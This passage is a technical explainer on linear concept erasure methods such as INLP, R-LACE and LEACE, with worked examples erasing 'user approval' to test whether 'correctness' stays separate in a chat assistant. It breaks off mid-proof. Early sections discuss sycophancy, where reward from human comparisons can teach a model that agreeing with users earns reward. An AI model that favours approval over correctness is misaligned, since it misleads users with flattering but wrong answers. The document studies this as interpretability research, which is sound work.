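# Linear concept erasure as a test of whether two correlated concepts are separate in a neural network

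## Correlated concepts, probes and the erase-and-test experiment

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods that edit a neural network's internal activity so that a simple classifier can no longer read a chosen concept from it. Researchers first built these methods to remove gender and other protected attributes from language-processing systems. They can also use them to test whether two concepts that usually occur together are separate in a network. To do this, they erase one concept, then check whether a classifier still finds the other and whether the network's behaviour still depends on it.

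This section uses two concepts inside a chat assistant as its running example, "the user will approve of this answer" and "this answer is correct". The concepts differ because a user can like a wrong answer or dislike a right one, but in most training data the answers people approve of are also correct and useful. Developers train assistants partly on human comparisons between answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 such comparisons from one dataset and found that answers were more likely to be preferred if they were truthful or if they matched what the user already believed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that preferred answers in three datasets were modestly more validating than rejected ones, often in cases where the user was right. For valid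 factual claims, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 percentage points. Even when agreement is rewarded because the user is right, a model can learn that agreement itself earns reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same risk for reward models, the scoring systems that developers fit to human comparisons and then use to train the assistant.

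Now suppose that a researcher trains a classifier to find correctness inside such an assistant, and it works well. It may be reading approval. Take 100 invented answers:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 | 5 |
| Not approved | 5 | 45 |

A classifier that uses only approval gives the right correctness label to 90 of these answers. The test erases approval, the target concept (A), and then measures correctness, the second concept (B).

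### What a probe reads

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, layer after layer. The list at a given layer, often thousands of numbers long, is the representation (or activation vector) of the input there, written x. It is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction in that space is a set of weights w, one per entry, and the position of x along the direction is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

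A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's representations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where b is a constant, and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015 work on word vectors. It also points out that a probe's accuracy doesn't show what the model does with its representations, because the probe is trained only on stored representations after the model has learned its own task.

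Two statistics recur throughout this subject. The mean difference for a concept is the average representation of the examples that have it, minus the average of those that lack it. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. It is positive when they rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. For a concept with labels 0 and 1 the two statistics are tied. If a share p of the examples has concept A, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations with and without it, then

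Cov(x, A) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The representation therefore has zero covariance with the label exactly when the two means coincide.

A made-up network with only two numbers per answer shows how a correlation in the data can affect a concept's direction. The first number is +1 for approved answers and −1 for the rest, and the second is +1 for correct answers and −1 for the rest, so each concept has its own number. Over the 100 answers above, the correct ones average (0.8, 1) and the incorrect ones (−0.8, −1). The mean difference for correctness is therefore (1.6, 2), which contains nearly as much approval as correctness. The covariance matrix, which is the table of covariances between the numbers, has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of this matrix corrects for the correlation and gives (0, 2), which is correctness alone.

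Correcting for covariance does not always help. Marks and Tegmark (2023) probed Meta's LLaMA-2 models for the truth of simple statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they describe a case where another feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. In that case, the plain mean difference points along the truth direction, while a covariance-corrected probe tilts away from it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a fitted probe can put weight on a correlated concept's features even when its own concept's features alone would give perfect accuracy.

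A probe's high accuracy does not reveal whether its score mixes two concepts, and Klein (2026) gives a short argument for why in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T and N be two concepts, each 0 or 1. The mixed score T + 0.5N is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most 0.5 when T = 0, so it ranks every example with T = 1 above every example with T = 0, just as the score T does. But only the mixed score changes when N changes alone.

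Klein then measured the effect in real models. The probes scored restaurant reviews for service, and in their training data the verdicts on service and food matched 90% of the time. Klein used edits that reversed the verdict on food and left the verdict on service unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B probes whose accuracy was nearly the best, these edits moved the "service" score by 46% to 89% of the distance between good-service and bad-service reviews. With uncorrelated training data, the shift fell to between 2% and 28%. Most of the contamination came from the correlation in the probe's training data, which a researcher can change.

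A similar confusion affects probes for truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely nonfactual text. Some of these probes also separated true from false translations well, because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. On other datasets, especially those where true statements were the unlikely ones, the probes did worse than chance. Even the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on truth itself cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because the statements they used were all uncontroversial.

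*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe may decode a property with high accuracy even though later layers never use it. Marks and Tegmark found that two probes that classified about equally well had very different effects on a 13-billion-parameter model. They added each probe's direction to the model's activations to make it treat false statements as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success), the direction from logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, scored 0.13, while the mean difference from the same data scored 0.77.

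### The experiment in five steps

Since accuracy leaves these questions open, the erase-and-test experiment intervenes on the representation. For approval and correctness it runs as follows.

1. Label both concepts on the same set of answers. The set needs all four combinations; correct but disliked answers and wrong but liked ones are rare, and they are the only ones on which the two labels disagree.
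2. Fit an eraser for A. A linear eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. The fit uses the approval labels, and most erasers ignore the correctness labels.
3. Apply the eraser, either to stored representations or inside the running model, so that later layers receive the edited numbers.
4. Confirm that A is no longer linearly readable. A fresh linear probe for approval, trained on the erased representations, should do no better than a constant guess. This state is called linear guardedness. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that it holds exactly when all classes have the same mean representation.
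5. Measure B. A probe for correctness gives one kind of result, its accuracy before and after erasure. The model's own answers give another.

The confirmation in step 4 needs fresh data. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) used three separate sets of examples to fit the eraser, train the probe and run the final test. Some of the erased concept remained readable in the unseen examples, even with an eraser that guarantees complete linear removal on the data used to fit it.

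*MANCE* (2026) applies the procedure outside language, to an image model's representations of celebrity faces. It erases one attribute at a time and then checks the five attributes most correlated with it. For "male", the most correlated attribute is "wearing lipstick", with a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value, the same strength as in the table of invented answers.

Erasing A (approval) and then testing for B (correctness) does not settle whether the network keeps the two concepts separate. B can become harder to read even if they are separate, because an eraser fitted on correlated data removes whatever predicts approval, including part of correctness. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to tests that treat a drop in performance as proof that a model was using the erased concept. B can also survive when the concepts are entangled, because a linear eraser removes only the linear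 trace of A. Information about A that remains in nonlinear form may still support the reading of B or reach the model's later layers.

### Three claims that the test is asked to support

Researchers call two concepts "separate" in at least three senses, and a result can support one of them without being evidence for or against the others.

The weakest claim is separate decodability, which means that the representation distinguishes correct from incorrect answers among those with the same approval label. This claim is only about what information the representation contains. Probing for correctness after erasing approval gives fairly direct evidence about it, provided that the probe does not rely on approval information the erasure left behind.

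A claim that the concepts occupy different directions is about geometry, and it rests on the questionable assumption that each concept has a direction to compare. Naowarat and colleagues looked for gender in BERT, an early language model, with two estimation methods. Each method found a subspace (a set of directions and their combinations) from which gender was as readable as from the whole representation. But much gender information remained outside the subspace found by the ordinary classifier, and almost none remained outside the one found by the erasure method. The network encoded gender redundantly, so a statement about "the gender direction" depended on the method. Directions can also differ without being independent. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

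The claim of separate use is that the model's behaviour relies on correctness in a way that does not run through approval. Belrose and colleagues concede that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is often vague, and they give only a necessary condition, that the model's outputs carry information about the concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) takes a stricter standard from cognitive science called double dissociation, under which two processes count as distinct when each can be damaged while the other stays intact. By that standard, showing that correct answers survive the erasure of approval is half of the evidence. The experiment must also show that approval-seeking survives when correctness is erased. Baez and colleagues added directions to the activations instead of erasing them, and found that two kinds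 of sycophancy were closely aligned in one model and more distinct in another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports separately adjustable directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement.

None of these claims implies the next. A probe can decode a concept that the model doesn't use, and a model can represent two concepts along different directions in one layer but merge them in the next.

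### From gender directions to LEACE

This line of work began with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that differences such as "he" minus "she" pointed along a common gender direction, and that the positions of occupations along it followed gender stereotypes. They removed the component in that direction from gender-neutral words but kept it in gendered words such as "brother". They already saw the problem of correlated concepts. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lie toward the male end of the gender direction, but they are also close to each other for reasons unrelated to gender.

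Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information survived this removal. They took the 5,000 words that leaned most strongly male or female before the edit, trained a nonlinear classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The classifier recovered the original lean with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before the edit. They concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

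Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked direction with learned ones. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear probe works. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. The purpose was still fairness, but Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) then used erasure as a research tool in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased grammatical properties inside BERT and measured how much its word predictions changed. The change had little relation to how accurately a probe had predicted each property. They also warned that INLP may remove correlated properties along with the intended one.

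LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) followed in 2023 and replaced the repeated training of probes with a single formula. It makes the smallest change to the representations, in mean squared distance, of any map of the form Px + b that achieves linear guardedness. A small overall change can still affect a concept that a researcher wants to keep. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) therefore introduces SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an earlier version), which also keeps the covariance between the representation and a chosen second label unchanged. For example, a researcher erasing approval could choose correctness as the second label. *MANCE* uses nonlinear probes to look for what remains of a concept, including in representations that LEACE has already edited.

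## How a linear eraser removes a concept

A linear eraser multiplies every representation by a matrix that deletes one or more directions. The main methods differ in how they choose those directions and what they put in place of the deleted part. To see the differences, suppose a layer stores two numbers for each answer, x₁ = s + a and x₂ = s, where a is +1 for an approved answer and −1 for any other, and s is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The four combinations of approval and length occur equally often, so approval and length are independent.

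| Answer | a | s | (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, long | +1 | +1 | (2, 1) |
| Approved, short | +1 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| Not approved, long | −1 | +1 | (0, 1) |
| Not approved, short | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) |

Here x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so the covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The covariance between x and approval, written σ, is (1, 0), because only x₁ varies with approval. An appendix to *LEACE* contains the same four points with the coordinates swapped.

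### INLP: removing one probe after another

INLP starts from a trained linear probe with weights w. The representations for which w·x = 0 form its nullspace. Subtracting the component of x along w moves x into the nullspace:

x′ = x − w (w·x)/(w·w).

After this step the probe gives every answer the same score. The full procedure has four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict approval.
2. Project all representations onto its nullspace.
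3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project again.
4. Stop when the newest classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Each classifier trains on what the earlier projections left, so its weights are at right angles to all the earlier weights. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension. Multiplying dozens of projection matrices would accumulate rounding errors, so Ravfogel and colleagues store the weight vectors and compute the combined projection from all of them at once.

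In the example, the first classifier has weights (1, −1), so its score is x₁ − x₂, which equals a and is right for every answer. Projecting onto its nullspace replaces both numbers with their average, s + a/2. That average is 1.5 or −0.5 for approved answers and 0.5 or −1.5 for the others, so a new classifier with a threshold at 1 still labels three answers out of four correctly. The second round deletes the only remaining direction, which sets both numbers to zero and removes length along with approval. Deleting x₁ alone would have been enough to remove approval.

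INLP took two rounds because a classifier's weight vector generally does not point along the difference between the class means, which is (2, 0) here. The weights (1, −1) are the best ones for reading approval because subtracting x₂, which contains nothing about approval, cancels the effect of length on x₁. But deleting that direction does not bring the two class means together. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for least-squares probes in general, INLP's first direction is Σ⁻¹σ, while the single direction whose removal suffices is σ.

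Another reason is that many INLP experiments use support vector machines as classifiers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out that such a classifier maximises the gap between two classes, so when the classes are separable, only the points on their outer edges determine its weights. The interior points, usually the majority, have no influence, and a projection along w can leave them well separated.

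The number of rounds can therefore overstate how many directions a concept occupies. INLP used 35 rounds on word embeddings and 300 classifiers on BERT's representations of biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues took this as a sign that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Later methods removed the same linear information by deleting one direction, so the count depended more on how INLP searches than on how the embeddings store gender. Choosing directions by training still worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions such as "he" minus "she" reduced it only to 80.7%.

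Extra rounds of INLP also have effects unrelated to the concept. After 35 rounds of erasing gender, the similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgements, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this improvement came after gender was already close to unreadable. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute it to the loss of dimensions in general, and they obtained an average of 0.478 from one targeted projection followed by 34 random ones. Likewise, when INLP erases approval and a test of correctness then changes, the loss of dimensions may explain part or all of the change. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first round can mix the features of the two concepts in a way that later rounds cannot undo, and that enough rounds can reduce the whole representation to zero.

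### Three methods that target the covariance

Mean projection removes the difference between the class means, μ₁ − μ₀, in one step, so that the two means coincide. In the example, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), which erases approval and keeps length. On word embeddings with two gender classes, Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6% with one projection, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The projection also disturbed the space less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP. However, mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme points can pull a mean away from most of its class.

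Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends the idea to concepts with several values. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, compute the cross-covariance matrix, which contains the covariance of every number in the representation with every label. A singular value decomposition then ranks directions by how strongly they vary with the labels, and SAL deletes the top k. For a two-valued concept, SAL is equivalent to mean projection, so deleting one direction should be enough. In their test on word embeddings, however, deleting one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. This may be because their formula averages the raw products of representations and labels, which equals the covariance only if the data are already centred to have mean zero.

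R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) deletes a number of directions chosen by the experimenter. It looks for the projection that makes the best probe's loss as high as possible. For least-squares probes, a formula shows that the direction to delete is σ. No such formula is known for classification, and the search is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches over all weighted averages of projections, a set called the Fantope. It repeatedly trains the probe, changes the matrix to raise the probe's loss, and moves to the nearest matrix in the set. On BERT's representations of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted one direction with R-LACE and reduced accuracy in predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the level of a constant guess. Accuracy in predicting profession fell by 0.3 percentage points. INLP needed about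 100 rounds for a similar effect on gender, and profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points.

The R-LACE experiments also erased concepts from the raw pixels of face photographs, where the effect is visible. Deleting one direction for "glasses" put something like sunglasses on every face. Linear erasure makes examples with and without a concept indistinguishable to a linear probe, but it does not make them all resemble examples without the concept. Erasing an assistant's approval signal therefore does not necessarily put the assistant in the state it would be in for a disapproved answer.

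### Why equal means are enough

These methods rest on the theorem that linear guardedness holds exactly when all class means are equal. The means are equal exactly when the cross-covariance between representation and label is zero, because the formula relating Cov(x, A) to the mean difference applies to each class.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness takes a few lines. Let z be the concept label, let w·x + b be any linear probe, and let L be its loss, a measure of error that is convex in the probe's output. Squared error and the logistic loss both qualify. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applying it within each class gives

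E[L(w·x + b, z)] ≥ E[L(w·E[x | z] + b, z)] = E[L(w·μ + b, z)].

The last step uses the assumption that every class mean E[x | z] equals the overall mean μ. Since w·μ + b is the same number for every example, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess. Every linear probe therefore has a loss at least as high as that of some constant guess.

Conversely, suppose that the means differ, and that a logistic probe has zero weights and always predicts the true share p of positive examples. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z), which is nonzero because the means differ. A small step of the weights along Cov(x, z) therefore lowers the loss, so some linear probe does better than the constant guess. *LEACE* contains a version of this argument for any number of classes.

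In the theorem, "better than a constant guess" means a lower expected convex loss, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that nine in ten approved answers have a score of 1 and the tenth has −9, while nine in ten disapproved answers have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both classes have a mean of zero, so logistic regression gives the score no weight, but a threshold at zero still labels 90% of the answers correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example has a higher score than a random negative one, which is 81% in this example. Classes with equal means can also differ in other ways, such as spread, and *MANCE* shows that a nonlinear probe can use these differences.

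By the theorem, an eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b produces linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix Cov(x, z) to zero, because Cov(Px + b, z) = P Cov(x, z). The kernel of P must therefore contain those columns. For approval the matrix has one column, σ, and for k classes the kernel needs at most k − 1 dimensions. Mean projection meets the condition, as do SAL when it deletes every direction with nonzero covariance and the zero matrix, which maps every representation to zero. The condition restricts only the kernel of P, so many matrices satisfy it, and choosing among them requires a second criterion.

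### LEACE: the smallest edit

LEACE minimizes the mean squared change, the average of |r(x) − x|². In the example, each number in the edited representation must be a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ that has no covariance with approval. Any weight on x₁ would create such covariance, so only multiples of x₂ are allowed. LEACE therefore leaves x₂ unchanged and replaces x₁ with the multiple of x₂ closest to it in mean square. The coefficient is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂. Both are 1, so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂).

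For real representations with thousands of numbers, LEACE does this by whitening, projecting and unwhitening. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, W = Σ^(−1/2), after which all the numbers are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The eraser is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that W times the cross-covariance matrix spans. If some directions in the data have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse. The formula centres the representation, whitens it, isolates the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. Whitening matters because two weighted sums of whitened numbers are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are at right angles. The closest uncorrelated sum is then an ordinary perpendicular projection.

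The example has round numbers at each stage.

1. Whitening: W is 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3). It sends σ = (1, 0) to (2, −1)/√5, which has length 1.
2. Projection: the component of Wx along that direction is x₁ − x₂, which equals a.
3. Unwhitening: the direction (2, −1)/√5 returns to (1, 0).
4. Subtraction: (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)(1, 0) = (x₂, x₂).

For a single concept the whole calculation shortens to an expression that *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses:

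r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ].

In this form, the bracket in the numerator is the score of a probe with weights Σ⁻¹σ. INLP with least-squares probes finds the same weights in its first round, and it both measures the concept and subtracts along them. Mean projection does both along σ. LEACE measures along Σ⁻¹σ, which gives the best linear estimate of the concept, and subtracts along σ, the direction in which the class means differ.

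| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Approval linearly readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | both numbers (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | No |
| Mean projection or SAL | (0, x₂) | 2 | No |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | No |

The LEACE matrix in the example has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). It is a projection, because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, and it is oblique, because it is not symmetric. It moves points horizontally onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, replacing x₁ with the best estimate of its approval-free part, computed from x₂. The orthogonal projection moves points onto the vertical axis, which sets x₁ to zero and discards the information about length that x₁ contained. Earlier work preferred orthogonal projections because they send each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. That reasoning assumes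 the subspace is fixed, but guardedness fixes only the projection's kernel, not its range.

The same matrix is optimal for every weighting of the squared changes, because it minimises the squared change in each coordinate separately. Projecting out the normalised mean difference is a common way to suppress a behaviour in generative models. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that LEACE reduces to this projection when the data have mean zero and the numbers are uncorrelated with variance 1. In the example the numbers are correlated, and the two methods give different results.

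Oblique projections can lengthen a vector. In the example, the answer at (0, 1) moves to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer of several language models, the representations in some layers grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, they mix the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection whenever the edited data would have more total variance than the original. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send the cross-covariance to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

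### Oracle LEACE: erasing with the true labels

Ordinary LEACE needs labels only while a researcher fits it. Afterwards it estimates the concept from x and can edit unlabelled examples. The research group EleutherAI also describes Oracle LEACE, which uses the true label of each example when editing it. The method predicts x from the label by linear regression and keeps the residual, shifted so that the overall mean stays the same. For a label z of 0 or 1, with a share p of positive examples and mean difference δ, this becomes

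x′ = x + (p − z)δ.

When the classes are equally common, the eraser subtracts half the mean difference from every approved answer and adds half to every other answer.

In the four-point example, Oracle LEACE gives the same result as LEACE because x₁ − x₂ determines approval exactly. Usually, Oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit. The two formulas imply that, for a single label, Oracle LEACE's mean squared change is R² times that of LEACE, where R² is the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on x explains. If the regression explains only a quarter of the variance in approval, LEACE's mean squared change is four times as large as Oracle LEACE's.

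The smaller edit is risky because it makes the edited representation depend directly on the label. Suppose a layer has one number, which is 1 for 60% of approved answers and 40% of disapproved answers, and 0 for the rest. The class means differ by 0.2, so δ is 0.2. If the two classes are equally common, oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from the number for approved answers, giving −0.1 or 0.9, and adds 0.1 for disapproved answers, giving 0.1 or 1.1. Both classes now have a mean of 0.5, so linear guardedness holds. But each of the four values occurs in only one class, so the best accuracy a nonlinear classifier can reach rises from 60% to 100%.

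EleutherAI observed this effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It recommends the oracle version mainly for frozen models, which cannot adapt to these traces. In the approval test, a newly trained nonlinear probe for correctness could therefore use information about the approval labels that the eraser added to the data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add such information because its output is a fixed function of x.

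### The test on biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. BERT turned each biography into a representation, and a logistic regression classifier predicted the profession from it. Gender and profession are correlated because some professions contain many more women than others. The experiment therefore has the same structure as the test of approval and correctness, with gender as the target concept and profession as the second concept.

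Erasing gender meant deleting one dimension. In a comparison with INLP and R-LACE, only LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to random accuracy with a small edit, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The experiment also measured the classifier's bias as the gap between its true positive rates for women and men in each profession. For nurses, the true positive rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. Erasure reduced the root mean square of the gaps across all professions from 0.198 to 0.084. It also reduced the correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it from 0.867 to 0.392.

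Refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations restored accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, which reversed about two-thirds of the reduction from erasure. This can happen because linear guardedness guarantees only that every linear score has the same average for women and men across the whole dataset, while the gap compares women and men within one profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted that a dataset can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains readable among the nurses alone, so in some of their INLP experiments they trained the classifiers on one randomly chosen profession per round. A refitted classifier can learn to use whatever gender information remains within professions, which probably explains part of the increase in the gap.

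After LEACE made the mean representation the same for each gender, accuracy on profession fell only slightly, which shows that BERT's representations of these biographies still contained enough other linear information to predict most professions.

### What "least change" does not promise

LEACE minimises the total change across all directions in the representation, and a concept of interest may contribute very little to that total. In a layer of 1,000 uncorrelated numbers with variance 1, setting one number to zero removes a thousandth of the total variance but destroys any concept that only that number carries. The LEACE formula does not use the correctness labels, so the result is the same whether the deleted part contains none of the layer's information about correctness or all of it. SPLINCE adds the second concept's labels to the calculation for this reason. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026)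 notes that LEACE's guarantee does not assume that an unrelated task will survive.

In an extreme case, even the smallest change that erases a concept removes all the information in the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole vector, instead of a single label, as the concept to erase. If the cross-covariance matrix between the representation and that vector is invertible, the only matrix P that sends it to zero is the zero matrix, so LEACE replaces every representation with the mean. This happens even when the covariances are small, because the kernel condition depends on which directions covary with the concept, not on how strongly they do.

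In a milder example with a single target, the astronomy study used LEACE to erase the linear trace of an object's spatial extent from a model's internal representations. It then tested a probe for redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to estimate distance. The probe explained 0.918 of the variance in redshift before the erasure and 0.865 after it. A control eraser lowered this share only to 0.908, so most of the loss was specific to the erased direction.

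## Damage caused by correlation between the labels

When approval and correctness are correlated in the data used to fit a linear eraser, erasing approval can remove most of the information a probe uses to predict correctness, even if the network stores the two concepts in separate activation values.

### A collapse with separate axes

Let A (approval) and B (correctness) each be +1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.8, as in the table of 100 invented answers. A layer stores two numbers per answer:

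x₁ = B + noise and x₂ = A + noise.

The two noise terms are independent, each with variance 0.25. By construction, the network represents the two concepts separately, each on its own axis. Before erasure, a linear regression on x₁ and x₂ explains 83% of the variance in B. Regression on x₁ alone explains 80%, and x₂ adds three percentage points because approved answers are usually correct.

The covariance between x and approval is σ_A = (0.8, 1). Its first entry is not zero, because x₁ contains B and B correlates with A. LEACE has to send this vector to zero, and in two dimensions that leaves a single usable weighted sum:

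x₁ − 0.8x₂ = B − 0.8A + noise.

This sum has covariance 0.36 with B and variance 0.77, so a retrained linear probe for B reaches an R² of 0.36²/0.77 = 0.17. The probe's R² has fallen by four-fifths, even though neither number in the layer mixed the two concepts.

Most of the accuracy is lost on the common answers, the 90 out of 100 for which approval and correctness agree. For these, B − 0.8A is only 0.2 or −0.2, which is small compared with the noise's standard deviation of 0.64. For the other 10, it is 1.8 or −1.8. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold at zero gives the right label for 62% of the common answers and nearly all the rare ones. Overall accuracy falls from 98% to 66%.

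*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in photographs of birds, most of which show land birds on land and waterbirds on water. After INLP, R-LACE or LEACE erased the background concept, classifiers for the type of bird did much worse on common combinations, such as land birds on land, than on rare ones.

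The apparent damage also depends on the measure. Without noise, the surviving sum would be exactly ±0.2 or ±1.8. R² would still fall, to 0.36, but a threshold at zero would label every answer correctly.

The result changes if the researcher fits the eraser on data where approval and correctness are independent. The covariance with approval is then (0, 1), so LEACE deletes x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. This eraser leaves an R² of 0.80 for B when applied to the original correlated answers. Fitting the eraser within each value of B also gives 0.80. The network is the same in all three cases, so the fall to 0.17 is due to the fitting data.

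The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. An eraser fitted on balanced labels leaves 0.80 in every row.

| Correlation of A and B | Answers on which they agree | R² for B before | R² for B after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

### The sin²θ rule

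A researcher can compute this loss before erasing anything. Let σ_B be the covariance between x and B. Whitening, the first stage of LEACE, turns the two covariance vectors into a = Wσ_A and b = Wσ_B.

1. In whitened coordinates, the best linear predictor of B has weights b and explains a variance of |b|². The R² for B is therefore |b|²/Var(B).
2. LEACE removes the component along a. The directions at right angles to a keep their variance of 1 and stay uncorrelated.
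3. The part of b at right angles to a has squared length |b|² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between a and b.
4. Unwhitening is an invertible map, so a retrained linear probe can undo it, and the R² after erasure is sin²θ · |b|²/Var(B).

B therefore keeps a share sin²θ of its R². In the original coordinates,

cos θ = σ_AᵀΣ⁻¹σ_B / √(σ_AᵀΣ⁻¹σ_A · σ_BᵀΣ⁻¹σ_B).

In the example cos θ is 0.89, so θ is about 27° and sin²θ is 0.20. Multiplying 0.83 by 0.20 gives 0.17 again.

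The expression for cos θ also gives the correlation between the best linear predictions of A and B. The more strongly these predictions correlate, the more LEACE damages B. If both predictions are exact, their correlation equals the correlation r between the labels, and B keeps 1 − r² of its R². Noise increases the loss because each prediction then also uses the other concept's number. In the example, this raises cos θ to 0.89, although the labels correlate at only 0.8.

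The rule assumes a single target label and a least-squares probe retrained without regularisation. Under those conditions, SPLINCE does no better than LEACE, even though SPLINCE keeps the covariance between x and B. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that projections with the same kernel give identical predictions once such a probe is refitted. Overlapping directions can also produce a small angle in balanced data, so a small angle does not necessarily mean that the labels are correlated.

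### Two sources of covariance with approval

The law of total covariance separates the part of σ_A that comes from correctness from the part that does not:

Cov(x, A) = E[Cov(x, A | B)] + Cov(E[x | B], E[A | B]).

The first term on the right is the average covariance between the representation and approval among answers that are equally correct. The second term is the covariance due to B. Correct and incorrect answers differ in both mean representation and approval rate, so the representation covaries with approval even if it contains no other information about approval. This term always points along the mean difference for B, and it grows with the association between the labels.

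In the example, the part within each value of B is (0, 0.36), which points exactly along the approval axis. The part that runs through B is larger, at (0.8, 0.64). Adding it turns the deleted direction towards the correctness axis, to (0.8, 1).

### Why no representation can meet both standards

*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by Haijun He and colleagues, contains a November 2026 proof that, when the labels are associated, no eraser can make approval unreadable to linear probes both overall and among answers of equal correctness while leaving correctness readable to them.

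The proof needs only averages. Suppose approval is linearly guarded within each value of B. Then approved and disapproved answers have the same mean among the correct answers, m₁, and the same mean among the incorrect ones, m₀. Let a share s₁ of approved answers be correct, and a share s₀ of the others. The two approval groups then have the means

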